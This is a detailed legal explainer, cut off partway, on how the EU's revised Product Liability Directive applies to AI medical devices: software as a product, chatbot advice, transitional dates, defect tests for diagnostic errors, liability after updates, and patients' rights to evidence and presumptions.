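# EU product liability for AI medical devices after the revised Product Liability Directive

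## Which AI medical devices does the new law cover, and from when?

Product liability law makes companies pay for harm caused by their defective products. Directive 85/374 (the 1985 Directive) set the European Union's first common rules on it. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or the revised Directive, replaces those rules for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The most important change for medicine is the addition of software to the definition of a product. AI medical devices are software, or machines containing software, that use machine learning for a medical purpose, such as reading mammograms, spotting a stroke on a brain scan or calculating an insulin dose.

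Suppose a program that reads chest X-rays misses a tumour, and the patient's treatment starts a year late. Under fault-based liability, the patient must prove that someone, such as the radiologist or the software company, failed to take the care the law requires. Under no-fault liability, the patient must prove the damage, a defect in the program and the causal link between them. The manufacturer is then liable regardless of the care it took, even if it tested the program for years. A program is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

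The revised Directive covers only no-fault liability. National law still governs claims based on fault or on a contract, and a patient can bring them alongside a product claim. In Germany, for instance, the federal government's implementing bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), leaves the Civil Code's general rules on wrongful injury in force alongside the new Act. A companion EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

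Two other EU laws regulate these devices, and public authorities enforce both. The Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) sets safety and performance requirements for devices. It also covers software that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets safety duties for AI systems. A breach of either law may help a patient in court, but the right to damages has to come from liability law.

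Those two laws are regulations, which apply in every member state as they stand. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own law, a step called transposition. A patient in Munich will therefore sue under the German Product Liability Act, not the revised Directive itself. The national versions should differ little, since Article 3 forbids member states from being stricter or more lenient than the Directive unless it expressly allows them to.

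### Software as a product

The 1985 Directive defined a product as any movable, and explicitly included electricity. A CT scanner clearly qualified, and faulty code inside it could make it defective. Lawyers disagreed about whether a program that a hospital downloads or uses through a browser was also a product. Some argued that it was, because the inclusion of electricity proved that a product need not be tangible, and a bad program can injure a patient just as a bad valve can. Others argued that the legislature had to name electricity because intangible things otherwise fell outside the definition, and that software on a remote server is more like a service. The legislature cited legal uncertainty over the word "product" among its reasons for the reform.

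Article 4(1) of the revised Directive lists software as a product, alongside electricity and raw materials. It does not define software, which the German government believes keeps the term open to future technology. The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede a directive's articles and guide courts in reading them, give more detail. Recital 13 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the text sent for signature in September 2024, includes AI systems among its examples of software and treats their providers as manufacturers. Software is a product whether it is installed on a device, run in the cloud or rented by subscription.

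Standalone diagnostic software is now clearly covered. If a clinic pays a monthly fee to have software on a vendor's servers read its mammograms, that software is a product. It would still be one if the vendor supplied it free in the course of business.

Less changes for an algorithm inside a scanner, because the scanner was always a product. But the algorithm is now a product in its own right as well as a component of the scanner, so its developer can be liable to the patient alongside the scanner's manufacturer. The same applies to some online services. The law does not cover services in general, but it does cover digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions. Recital 17 gives the example of a health monitoring service that relies on a device's sensors. An internet connection does not count as such a service, but a device that becomes dangerous when the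 connection drops could itself be defective.

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. For example, a university group might post a program for outlining tumours on a public repository, and a company might build it into a commercial system for planning radiotherapy. If an error in the code harms a patient, the patient has a claim against the company but not the university group, because under recital 15 only the company has placed anything on the market.

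Software supplied free of charge can still be commercial. Under recital 14, a supplier acts commercially if it takes personal data in return for the software and uses them for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian software businesses, Januschewsky (2026) doubts that the exemption covers a free tool on a company's website, but is not certain. If a hospital downloads the university's program and runs it directly, the program may have no manufacturer, unless the hospital itself counts as one.

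### Chatbots and the rule on information

People also ask general chatbots medical questions. A chatbot that its provider does not intend for any medical purpose is probably not a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation. The revised Directive can still cover it, because Article 4(1) includes software regardless of its purpose.

The obstacle is another part of recital 13, which states that information is not a product and that product liability should therefore not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books and media files, or to mere source code. This rule comes from *Krone* (C-65/20), an Austrian case that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided in 2021 under the 1985 Directive. A newspaper had printed a health tip that recommended applying grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and leaving it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A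 reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the newspaper as a physical object, and the 1985 Directive did not apply to services.

In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner*, an expert opinion for the German parliament's legal affairs committee, Wagner (2026) concludes that product liability does not apply when a chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice, even if the user's health suffers. Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, relies on recital 13. He thinks the exclusion is also good policy, because a product safety test is poorly suited to weighing freedom of information against the rights of people whom speech can harm. But he concedes that the reasoning in *Krone* has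 weakened. The Court relied on the distinction between products and services, which the revised Directive has partly removed.

Another argument against the exclusion rests on the wording of Recital 13. Its examples of digital content, a media file or an e-book, exist before anyone opens them, whereas a chatbot composes its answer by running. The same recital describes software as "capable of causing damage through its execution". On this view, the defect lies in a program that produces dangerous answers, and the answer is only how the harm reaches the user.

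A broad reading of the exclusion would also exempt programs that read mammograms. Such a program outputs only information, a score or an outline on an image, and it harms patients only when someone acts on that information or is falsely reassured by it. The legislature cannot have meant to exempt these programs, because recital 48 discusses how a claimant might prove a case about an innovative medical device, machine learning or the inner workings of an AI system. A smoke alarm, the example in recital 33, also only gives information, and its failure to sound during a fire is evidence of a defect.

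Wagner avoids this difficulty by limiting the exclusion to information in the sense of communicative content. The mammogram score would then count as a product, but a chatbot's conversational advice would not. A chatbot that a company sells to clinics for sorting patients by urgency is harder to classify. It has a medical purpose and a safety function, and it would be strange if its maker escaped liability because its output is in sentences rather than numbers. The arguments are much closer for a general chatbot. Article 4(1) contains no exception for information, a recital cannot override an article, and no court has yet ruled on AI output under the new text.

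### Which date decides

Under Article 2(1), the revised Directive applies to products "placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026". The original date was 9 December. Article 21 repeals the 1985 Directive with effect from 9 December and keeps it in force only for products from before that date, so neither directive would have covered a device first placed on the market on 9 December 2026. A corrigendum, which is an official correction of a published law, closed this gap on 7 May 2026. The German government's February bill had already kept the old German Act for products up to and including 8 December.

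Which rules apply depends on when the product was placed on the market, not when the injury occurs. If a device placed on the market in 2025 injures someone in 2029, the 1985 rules govern the claim. "Placing on the market" means the first supply of a product in the Union, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. If a product is not supplied in this way before its first use, its first commercial use in the Union counts instead. The EU legislature gives medical devices as one example, and the German federal government has in mind devices that the manufacturer installs or deploys directly.

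EU product law normally applies the placing-on-the-market test to each individual item, not to the model. A scanner that its manufacturer first supplies in February 2027 should therefore come under the new law, even if the model dates from 2022. The test is harder to apply to cloud software, because one running copy may serve hundreds of hospitals. The revised Directive has no rule on whether each new subscription is a new placing on the market or whether the launch fixes the date for every later customer, and a court could defend either answer.

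Patients will be able to start new cases under the 1985 Directive until December 2036, because claims under it expire ten years after the product went into circulation. Patients harmed by older stand-alone software still face the dispute over whether software is a product under that Directive.

### Older devices that change

Such patients therefore have a reason to argue that an older device has since become a new one. Manufacturers update medical software after sale, and some AI systems keep learning from new data. Under recital 39, a substantially modified product counts as new once someone supplies it again or puts it into service. Recital 40 applies this to substantial modifications made through software updates or an AI system's continuous learning, and the modified product counts as new from the time of the change.

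Under Article 4(18), a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, the modification must pass both parts of the article's own test. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing one or raise the risk. A patch for a display error clearly fails this test. An update that allows a program for measuring lung nodules to rule out cancer without a radiologist probably passes. Continued learning is harder to classify, because a manufacturer that designed a device to learn can often say that it foresaw the change. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification similarly excludes changes that the provider planned for in the initial conformity assessment, the check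 that precedes sale.

Even a substantial modification may not bring an older device under the new law. Coverage under Article 2(1) depends on when a product is placed on the market, which Article 4(8) defines as when it is *first* made available, and recital 40 does not use the phrase "placing on the market". Article 17(1)(b) expressly restarts the ten-year limit for a substantially modified product, but Article 21, which deals with older products, has no similar rule. The German bill follows the same pattern. A manufacturer will argue that the legislature could have provided for modified products elsewhere but chose to do so only for time limits.

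The patient can answer that a new product must have its own first supply, and that under recital 40 this supply takes place when the product changes. This seems the better reading. If an outside company rebuilds a 2024 device in 2027 and sells it on, Article 8(2) makes that company a manufacturer, and it would be odd to apply the 1985 Directive, which has no equivalent rule. However, this interpretation rests largely on two recitals, and only the Court of Justice can confirm it.

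### National laws and what happens when they are late

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the revised Directive. In Germany, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), a notice on the website of the Bundestag, the German parliament, announced the vote for 8 October. A press release from the same week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the law had passed. According to Januschewsky, it was officially published on 27 October, about six weeks before the deadline.

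Austria is late. Its Ministry of Justice sent parliament a draft Product Liability Act 2026 only on 23 October, and the consultation ran until 12 November. According to Januschewsky, parliament's website still showed no government bill, which has to come before any debate and vote, on 4 December. The draft would replace the Austrian Act of 1988 and apply to products from after 8 December 2026.

If a cloud-based diagnostic program harms a patient in Graz, and its maker first sold it on 15 December 2026 with the Act of 1988 still in force, the patient cannot simply sue the maker under the revised Directive. The Court of Justice has held since *Marshall* (1986) that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party. A directive can bind the state and public bodies, such as the public health authority that lost as the employer in *Marshall*, so a public hospital that counts as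 the manufacturer of its own device might be in a weaker position than a company.

A patient suing a company has to rely on the old Act. Austrian courts must interpret it, as far as possible, in light of the revised Directive's wording and purpose, a duty the Court set out in *Marleasing* (1990). But that duty does not extend to contradicting the national text, and the 1988 Act defines a product as a movable *tangible* thing. A judge might be able to apply that definition to an algorithm inside a scanner, but it would be much harder to apply to a program on a remote server.

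If the claim fails for that reason, the patient can seek damages from the Austrian state. Under *Francovich* (1991), a member state owes damages to people who suffer loss because it did not transpose a directive meant to give them rights. In *Dillenkofer* (1996), the Court held that missing the deadline altogether is a serious enough breach in itself. The patient would still have to prove that the state's delay caused the loss, by showing that the product claim would have succeeded under a timely Austrian Act. That would require the same evidence about the program as the product claim itself.

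## When is an AI medical device defective, and who has to pay?

An AI device can harm a patient without being defective. Under Article 7(1) of the revised Directive, a device is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so the individual patient's expectations do not matter. Recital 30 separates safety from fitness for use, so a program that loads slowly is defective only if the delay endangers someone. *Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on liability in healthcare, criticises the definition for not covering inadequate performance that does not compromise safety. For diagnostic software this gap is small, because a program that performs badly is usually also unsafe.

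Courts must consider all the circumstances, and Article 7(2) lists nine of them. One is reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. Recital 31 gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration, and a radiologist at the end of a night shift is in a similar position. Courts must also consider a device's ability to keep learning after sale and the safety requirements in laws such as the Medical Device Regulation. A recall is relevant too, but under recital 34 courts cannot presume a defect from the recall alone.

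The last item on the list covers products whose very purpose is to prevent damage. Any failure to do so counts toward a finding of defectiveness. An alarm for dangerous heart rhythms clearly has that purpose. A program that reads mammograms probably does too, although its manufacturer could argue that it finds disease rather than preventing it.

A manufacturer cannot cure a defect with a warning or escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect (recital 31). The existence of a better product or a later version does not by itself prove that a device is defective (Article 7(3)).

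### Errors within the declared accuracy

Every diagnostic program makes mistakes, and manufacturers often publish how many to expect. Suppose the documentation for a mammogram program gives a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90 of every 100 cancers. If 60 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, the program will miss about six of them while working as documented. The revised Directive does not settle whether those six women can claim compensation, and no court has ruled on the question.

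The manufacturer can argue that harm alone does not make a device defective. Wagner (2025), in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, reads the new text this way and asks which safety measures a reasonable manufacturer would have taken in advance. On this view, a court should judge the program's design rather than its answer on one image. No design avoids every error, because a program that flags more cancers generally also sends more healthy women for biopsies. The AI Act also allows for some errors, since it requires high-risk systems to reach only an appropriate level of accuracy. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that these systems include devices that need a third-party check before sale, though the accuracy duty does not apply to medical devices yet.

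Comparing the program with doctors may also help the manufacturer. If radiologists working alone would have missed nine of the 60 cancers, the program's six misses are three fewer. The three women who benefit will never know it, but the six whose cancers were missed may sue. If the manufacturer had to compensate all six, the safer method could become the more expensive one.

The patient can reply that a published error rate is just a warning. Disclosing the rate in the manual does not make a program that misses four cancers in ten safe. An average can also hide poor performance in one group. Suppose 15 of the 60 women have dense breast tissue and the program misses four of them, but only two of the other 45. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but for women with dense tissue it is 73%. Such gaps are hard for outsiders to detect. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled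 Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Only 31 summaries gave the demographics of the study participants, and only 60 reported any assessment of bias.

The comparison with doctors can favour the patient as well. A program may beat radiologists on average and still miss a large tumour that any competent radiologist would have seen. A radiologist could not excuse that mistake by citing a good record, and the patient will argue that the public expects no less of a machine. The manufacturer can answer that a device is still safer overall if it misses a few obvious tumours but catches many hidden ones. That answer is weaker if the device works alone, because nobody will catch the obvious misses.

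Manufacturers also argue that their device only assists and that a doctor makes the decision. But doctors tend to accept a machine's output even when they should question it, which researchers call automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI, cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The study was small, and this figure does not mean that the AI increased total errors. But the study is good evidence that over-reliance is foreseeable, and Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias. If a screen displays "no finding" in a way that discourages a second look, a court could treat the display as a defect.

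The better view is that a device's declared accuracy is evidence of what the public may expect, but does not determine it. If the device errs no more often than declared, a miss should not count as a defect as long as that error rate is acceptable for patients like the claimant, given what competent doctors achieve and how busy staff actually use the device. A defect is much easier to establish when the device errs more often than its documentation states, because the manufacturer created the higher expectation.

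### Recalls and reported injuries

Most data on failures come from the United States. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 FDA-cleared devices to 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and 43% of the 182 came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death) for 36 of their 691 devices.

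Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added European data in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They searched the websites of 18 national regulators, 16 of them in the EU, for notices in which manufacturers tell users about corrective action. They found 179 notices on 39 of 903 devices, and 43 of the 903 had been recalled in the US. Devices that staff had not used as the manufacturer expected were recalled at about 3.3 times the rate of other devices, although the plausible range ran from no effect to more than ten times. This matters for the defect test because manufacturers are partly responsible for foreseeable misuse.

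The three samples overlap, so their totals cannot be added together. The totals also do not show the risk per patient, because the researchers did not compare the number of failures with how often hospitals used each device.

Many of the faults that led to recalls easily fit Article 7's definition of a defect. Lin and colleagues list software that flipped images, opened the wrong patient's scan for comparison or applied a dose to the wrong location. Another device could no longer perform its main function, detecting pauses in the heartbeat, after a partial electrical reset. A recall over poorly documented quality procedures is different, because poor documentation alone does not injure anyone. Slow start-up is a defect only where minutes matter. One recall for "low sensitivity" raises the question of declared accuracy again, and the answer depends on whether the device fell short of its documentation,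 an acceptable standard, or both.

Injury reports need more caution. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Tuoi Tre News, examined TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the three years or so before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas, and one suit alleges that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. The system's owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury, and FDA reports do not establish causes. If the allegations are true, a system that shows an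 instrument in the wrong place inside a patient's head would clearly be defective under Article 7, even if the manual had disclosed the 80% accuracy target.

### One faulty version, thousands of copies

A patient may know that a type of device is faulty but be unable to show that their own unit is. The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in 2015 in *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13 and C-504/13). The company had found that a sealing component in some of its pacemakers could degrade and drain the battery early, and that a magnetic switch in some of its implanted defibrillators could stick. Surgeons replaced the devices, and health insurers sued for the costs of surgery. Nobody had checked the removed pacemakers for the fault.

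The Court held that if products in a group or series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof that the individual unit is defective. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's summary, the Court reasoned that patients with such implants are particularly vulnerable and that the devices have an "abnormal potential for damage". The manufacturer also had to pay for replacement surgery if this was necessary to restore the expected level of safety. For the defibrillators, the German court had to decide whether switching off the magnetic function would have been enough.

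Recital 30 adopts the rule in slightly different words, allowing a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one "already proven to be defective". The recital mentions life-sustaining devices just before this, so a manufacturer can argue that the rule does not cover products such as a program that measures skin lesions.

Identical copies of one software version should count as a series. The case for this is stronger than with pacemakers, where many units might have worked for years. If version 4.2 of a program flips certain images, every copy contains the same error. But hospitals choose different settings and connect different scanners, and copies that learn locally stop being identical. A patient relying on another hospital's case would have to show that the fault lies in the shared code or model, not in the local set-up.

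The rule also has limits. One missed tumour does not prove that the version is defective, for the reasons already given. Even if the version is defective, a patient whose scan it read correctly has usually suffered no damage, because a hospital can normally fix software with an update, whereas the pacemaker patients needed an operation.

### Liability after the sale

Under the 1985 Directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product entered circulation. Article 11(1)(c) of the revised Directive keeps this defence, but Article 11(2) removes it for defects caused by software, updates, missing safety updates or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. Wagner describes the principle behind the reform as liability following control. The manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through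 another company.

If a company sells a hospital a stroke-detection program in January 2027 and in 2028 releases an update that makes the program miss small bleeds, the company is liable even though the original version was sound. It would also be liable if a contractor had supplied the update with the company's consent.

If a security hole becomes known in 2029 and the company does nothing, it is liable if attackers exploit the hole and a patient suffers harm, even though Recital 51 imposes no duty to supply updates. The company could avoid liability for the missing update if it had supplied one and the hospital had not installed it.

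The hospital then buys a new scanner, and the program becomes less accurate on the new images. Recital 51 is mainly about cybersecurity, so the company may argue that it is not liable for this kind of decline. But the binding text, Article 11(2)(c), covers any update "necessary to maintain safety", so the patient has the better argument, at least if the company knew that hospitals would change their scanners.

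Finally, the program may learn from the hospital's own cases and start to ignore a rare type of stroke. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for behaviour that causes harm, and recital 50 confirms this for machine-learning algorithms within the manufacturer's control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. Once those requirements apply to a medical device, such an agent would lack the safety that the law requires, however accurate it is on average.

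It is less clear when control ends. Article 4(5) refers to the ability to supply updates, so a company may still have control after it announces the end of support. A court would have to decide whether a company that has dismissed its engineers still has that ability.

### Defects that science could not discover

A manufacturer can still escape liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the company's own ignorance does not excuse it. The recital also applies this test to the whole period of control. If researchers publish a method in 2029 that exposes a flaw in a program released in 2027 and still under the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer will struggle to rely on the defence for later injuries. Letting it choose the earlier date would defeat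 the purpose of extending the test, although Article 11(1)(e) mentions the time of sale *or* the period of control.

The opacity of neural networks should rarely be enough to establish the defence. Even if nobody can explain why a program misses tumours in dense tissue, testing it on enough women with dense tissue will show that it does. The defence suits failures that no available test would have exposed, such as an interaction with a treatment that did not yet exist.

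Article 18 allows member states to restrict the development risk defence, which covers undiscoverable defects. They can keep existing restrictions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 Directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether. New restrictions must be proportionate, serve a public interest and apply only to specific categories of product, which could include AI medical devices. A state proposing one must normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. Patients harmed by the same undiscoverable defect could therefore receive compensation in one member state but not in another.

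A manufacturer can use legal compliance as a defence only if it shows that complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, so official clearance to sell the device is not enough.

### Who is liable

| Party | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | For any defect in the product, including in a component whose integration it controlled |
| Component maker | If its component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer controlled the integration |
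| Importer and authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider, such as a warehouse and dispatch company | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and neither an importer nor an authorised representative is in the EU |
| Distributor | If no liable company in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request |
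| Whoever substantially modifies the product | If it acts outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the product or puts it into service |

If several parties are liable, the patient can demand the full amount from any of them. They then divide the cost under national law. A scanner manufacturer can agree in advance not to recover the money from a small company that supplies it with an algorithm, but this does not affect the patient's claim.

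When a manufacturer of cloud software is based outside the EU, its authorised representative may be the most useful defendant. An American company that sells directly to a hospital in Lyon may have no importer, but the Medical Device Regulation requires it to appoint a representative in the EU.

Often a doctor has also made a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of medico-legal problems, suggests that the clinician's negligence may predominate when they follow an obviously implausible output, and the supplier's responsibility when the system behaves outside its specifications. This division affects who finally bears the cost, but it does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. Under Article 13(1), a court cannot reduce the award because a third party's act contributed to damage that a defect also caused. It can reduce the award only for the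 fault of the injured person or someone for whom that person is responsible. For example, a patient who ignores a safety update to an insulin app may receive less.

### Hospitals that build or retrain models

A hospital can be a manufacturer. Article 4(10)(c) includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and a hospital that develops its own program puts it into service when it first uses it on patients. This applies to a public hospital even if it sells nothing. In *Veedfald* (C-203/99), a Danish case from 2001, a defective fluid from a public hospital's pharmacy ruined a donor kidney. The Court of Justice held that public funding did not remove the economic character of the activity, and recital 26 now contains the same principle. A patient harmed by a sepsis alarm that a hospital developed itself can therefore claim without proving negligence.

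Retraining a purchased model is harder to classify. If the vendor authorises the retraining, the change remains within the vendor's control and the vendor stays liable. Including a retraining function may not count as consent, because under recital 18 a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component just by making it technically possible.

If the hospital retrains the model without the vendor's consent, it becomes a manufacturer only if the modification is substantial and it then supplies the model or puts it into service. The hospital's first use of the substantially modified model should count as putting it into service. Even if that term covers only products that nobody has yet placed on the market, a substantially modified product counts as new, so the vendor's earlier sale should not matter.

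Under Article 11(1)(g), someone who modifies a product is not liable if they can show that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This works well for a replaced battery, but retraining a neural network may alter millions of values throughout the model. A hospital that retrained its device would therefore have difficulty showing that the fault lay in an untouched part.

### What the patient receives, and until when

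The revised Directive covers losses from death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. Patients can recover losses such as treatment costs and lost income, and compensation for pain where national law provides it. The Directive also covers damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of private data, but not damage to the defective device itself or to equipment used only for work. A privacy breach, discrimination or a purely financial loss is not by itself grounds for a claim. Health insurers that have paid for treatment can sue in the patient's place where national law transfers the claim to them.

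As Wagner notes, the reform ends member states' power to cap a manufacturer's liability for personal injuries from the same defect, and it abolishes the 500 euro deductible for property damage. Germany previously set its cap at 85 million euros. A faulty software version can reach many patients, and if one had injured 5,000 people, the German cap would have left an average of 17,000 euros each.

The patient has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable party. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product was placed on the market or put into service, or after 25 years if the patient could not sue in time because the injury was slow to emerge. The longer period might apply if a program misses a tumour in 2027 that causes no symptoms until 2039, although the manufacturer could argue that the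 disease was slow to emerge, not the injury from the missed diagnosis.

Ordinary updates do not restart the ten-year period for claiming compensation. If a manufacturer sells a program in 2027 and a minor update introduces a dangerous error in 2036, a patient injured in 2038 is too late to claim, unless a substantial modification has started a new period.

A patient with a right to unlimited damages may still recover little from an insolvent company. Article 10(16) of the Medical Device Regulation therefore requires manufacturers to have sufficient financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk class, its type and the size of the company. The provision still refers to the 1985 Directive, but Article 21 of the revised Directive redirects such references to the new law. Article 10(16) sets no minimum amount, so a small software company's cover could run out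 before every patient has been paid.

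## How can a patient prove a claim against the manufacturer?

The patient must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The damage is usually the easiest to prove because medical records document it. The manufacturer holds most of the evidence about the defect, and the causal link depends on what would have happened if the program had worked. The revised Product Liability Directive leaves the standard of proof, meaning how convinced the judge must be, to national law.

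Under the 1985 Directive, 53% of rejected claims failed because of difficulty proving the defect or its link to the damage, according to the European Commission's 2018 evaluation. The evaluation identified at least 798 claims between 2000 and 2016. This count is incomplete because many disputes settle out of court, and it predates almost all medical AI.

Courts could already help such claimants by drawing inferences. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15), a French case from 2017, a man had developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research neither established nor ruled out a connection. The Court of Justice held that a judge may still infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence. The man's family relied on how soon the disease appeared, the lack of family history and the number of similar reports. But the Court also held that national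 law may not treat a fixed list of such facts as automatic proof, because that would reverse the burden of proof.

The same reasoning could help a patient harmed by AI. If a stroke-detection program starts missing bleeds in the week after an update, and three hospitals that changed nothing else report the same problem, a judge could infer a defect without anyone examining the model. *Sanofi Pasteur* allows this inference but does not require it. The revised Directive adds a right to the manufacturer's evidence and several presumptions that a court must apply.

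### Getting the manufacturer's records

Under Article 9, a court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the patient has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The Directive does not define plausibility, but the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) reports that the German government considers a claim plausible if it is coherent, meaning that it would succeed if the alleged facts were true (statement in the Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026*, 2026). If the patient alleges that the device missed a tumour, the old scan, the later diagnosis and a radiologist's opinion that the tumour was already visible should be enough.

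Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. A request for every document about a program will probably fail, but a request for the test results of the version that read the patient's scan should succeed. Recital 42 also covers documents that the manufacturer has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A court could order the manufacturer to sort existing test results by type of scanner, for example, though probably not to run a new clinical study. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a way that a layperson can understand.

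These records are the most useful ones to request:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Logs of the patient's examination | Which version ran, with which settings, and what it displayed |
| Version history | Whether an update came shortly before the error |
| Validation results by patient group and scanner | Whether a good average hides poor performance for patients like the claimant |
| Risk management file | Whether the manufacturer foresaw the error and what it did about it |
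| Complaints, incident reports and post-market reports | Whether the same error occurred elsewhere |

Most of these records should exist, because the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and to keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after the last device reaches the market. Logs are more likely to be lost, and the hospital may have the only copy. Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a patient who sues only the manufacturer may have no right under the Directive to the hospital's logs. Data protection law does entitle patients to a copy of their own scans and reports.

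A similar problem arises if the patient sues the EU representative of a foreign manufacturer, since Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. Rupert Bellinghausen, a product liability lawyer who acts only for companies, raised this at a hearing of the German parliament's legal affairs committee on 13 April 2026. He suggested that representatives might have to obtain the missing documents, according to the hearing transcript (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 31*, 2026). This problem is smaller for medical devices because the representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation, though that copy will not normally include logs or every complaint.

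Disclosure works in both directions. A manufacturer that shows it needs evidence for its defence can request the patient's earlier scans or medical history.

A court can order the disclosure of trade secrets, but it must be able to protect them. It can restrict who sees a document or attends a hearing, or release only a redacted version. Under the German bill, anyone who used confidential information outside the case would risk a fine of up to 100,000 euros or up to six months' detention. The DIHK objects that many secrets are worth more than the fine, and fears that competitors could finance a lawsuit to see them. It wants a procedure in which only the judge or a court-appointed expert sees the secret, as Austrian and French law allow.

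Wagner supports such a procedure, but told the Bundestag that claimants mainly want customer complaints and records of earlier injuries, which are not trade secrets. This is largely true of medical AI too. The model's internal values may be valuable secrets, but a patient can usually show from test results alone that a program performs badly.

National law also determines how specific a request must be, what further sanctions follow a refusal and whether a patient can get evidence before suing. The German bill contained no right to pre-trial disclosure. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) wanted one, so that injured people could assess their chances before taking on the cost of a lawsuit. Wagner sees little need for such a right. He expects manufacturers with good evidence to show it voluntarily to discourage hopeless claims, and advises patients to sue at once if a manufacturer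 refuses.

### Getting information through the authorities

The vzbv also wanted a right to evidence held by market surveillance authorities, which receive manufacturers' reports of safety problems. Wagner liked the idea but doubted that the revised Directive allows member states to introduce it.

Patients can also obtain evidence under Article 10(14) of the Medical Device Regulation. If an authority has reason to believe that a device has caused damage, it must, on request, help the injured patient or the patient's health insurer get the documentation that demonstrates the device's conformity. They can request this without filing a lawsuit, so the documentation can supply the facts that make a later claim plausible.

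The patient first has to persuade the authority that the device may have caused the damage. Data protection and, in most cases, intellectual property rights limit what the patient receives. The authority may also refuse if courts ordinarily deal with such disclosure. Authorities may use this exception more often now that Article 9 of the revised Directive gives claimants a right to evidence in court.

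### When the court must presume a defect

Article 10(2) lists three situations in which the court must presume that the product is defective. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

First, if the manufacturer withholds validation results that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the device was defective but not that the defect caused the harm. Martin Schmidt-Kessel, a law professor at Bayreuth, found this limit striking and told the Bundestag that Germany might be able to extend the presumption to causation. As it stands, a manufacturer could decide that withholding damaging data is worthwhile if the patient will struggle to prove causation anyway.

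A court must also presume a defect if the device breaches a mandatory safety requirement that protects against the kind of damage the patient suffered. For example, missing logs would count if the law required the device to keep them, but a mistake in the manufacturer's registered address would not.

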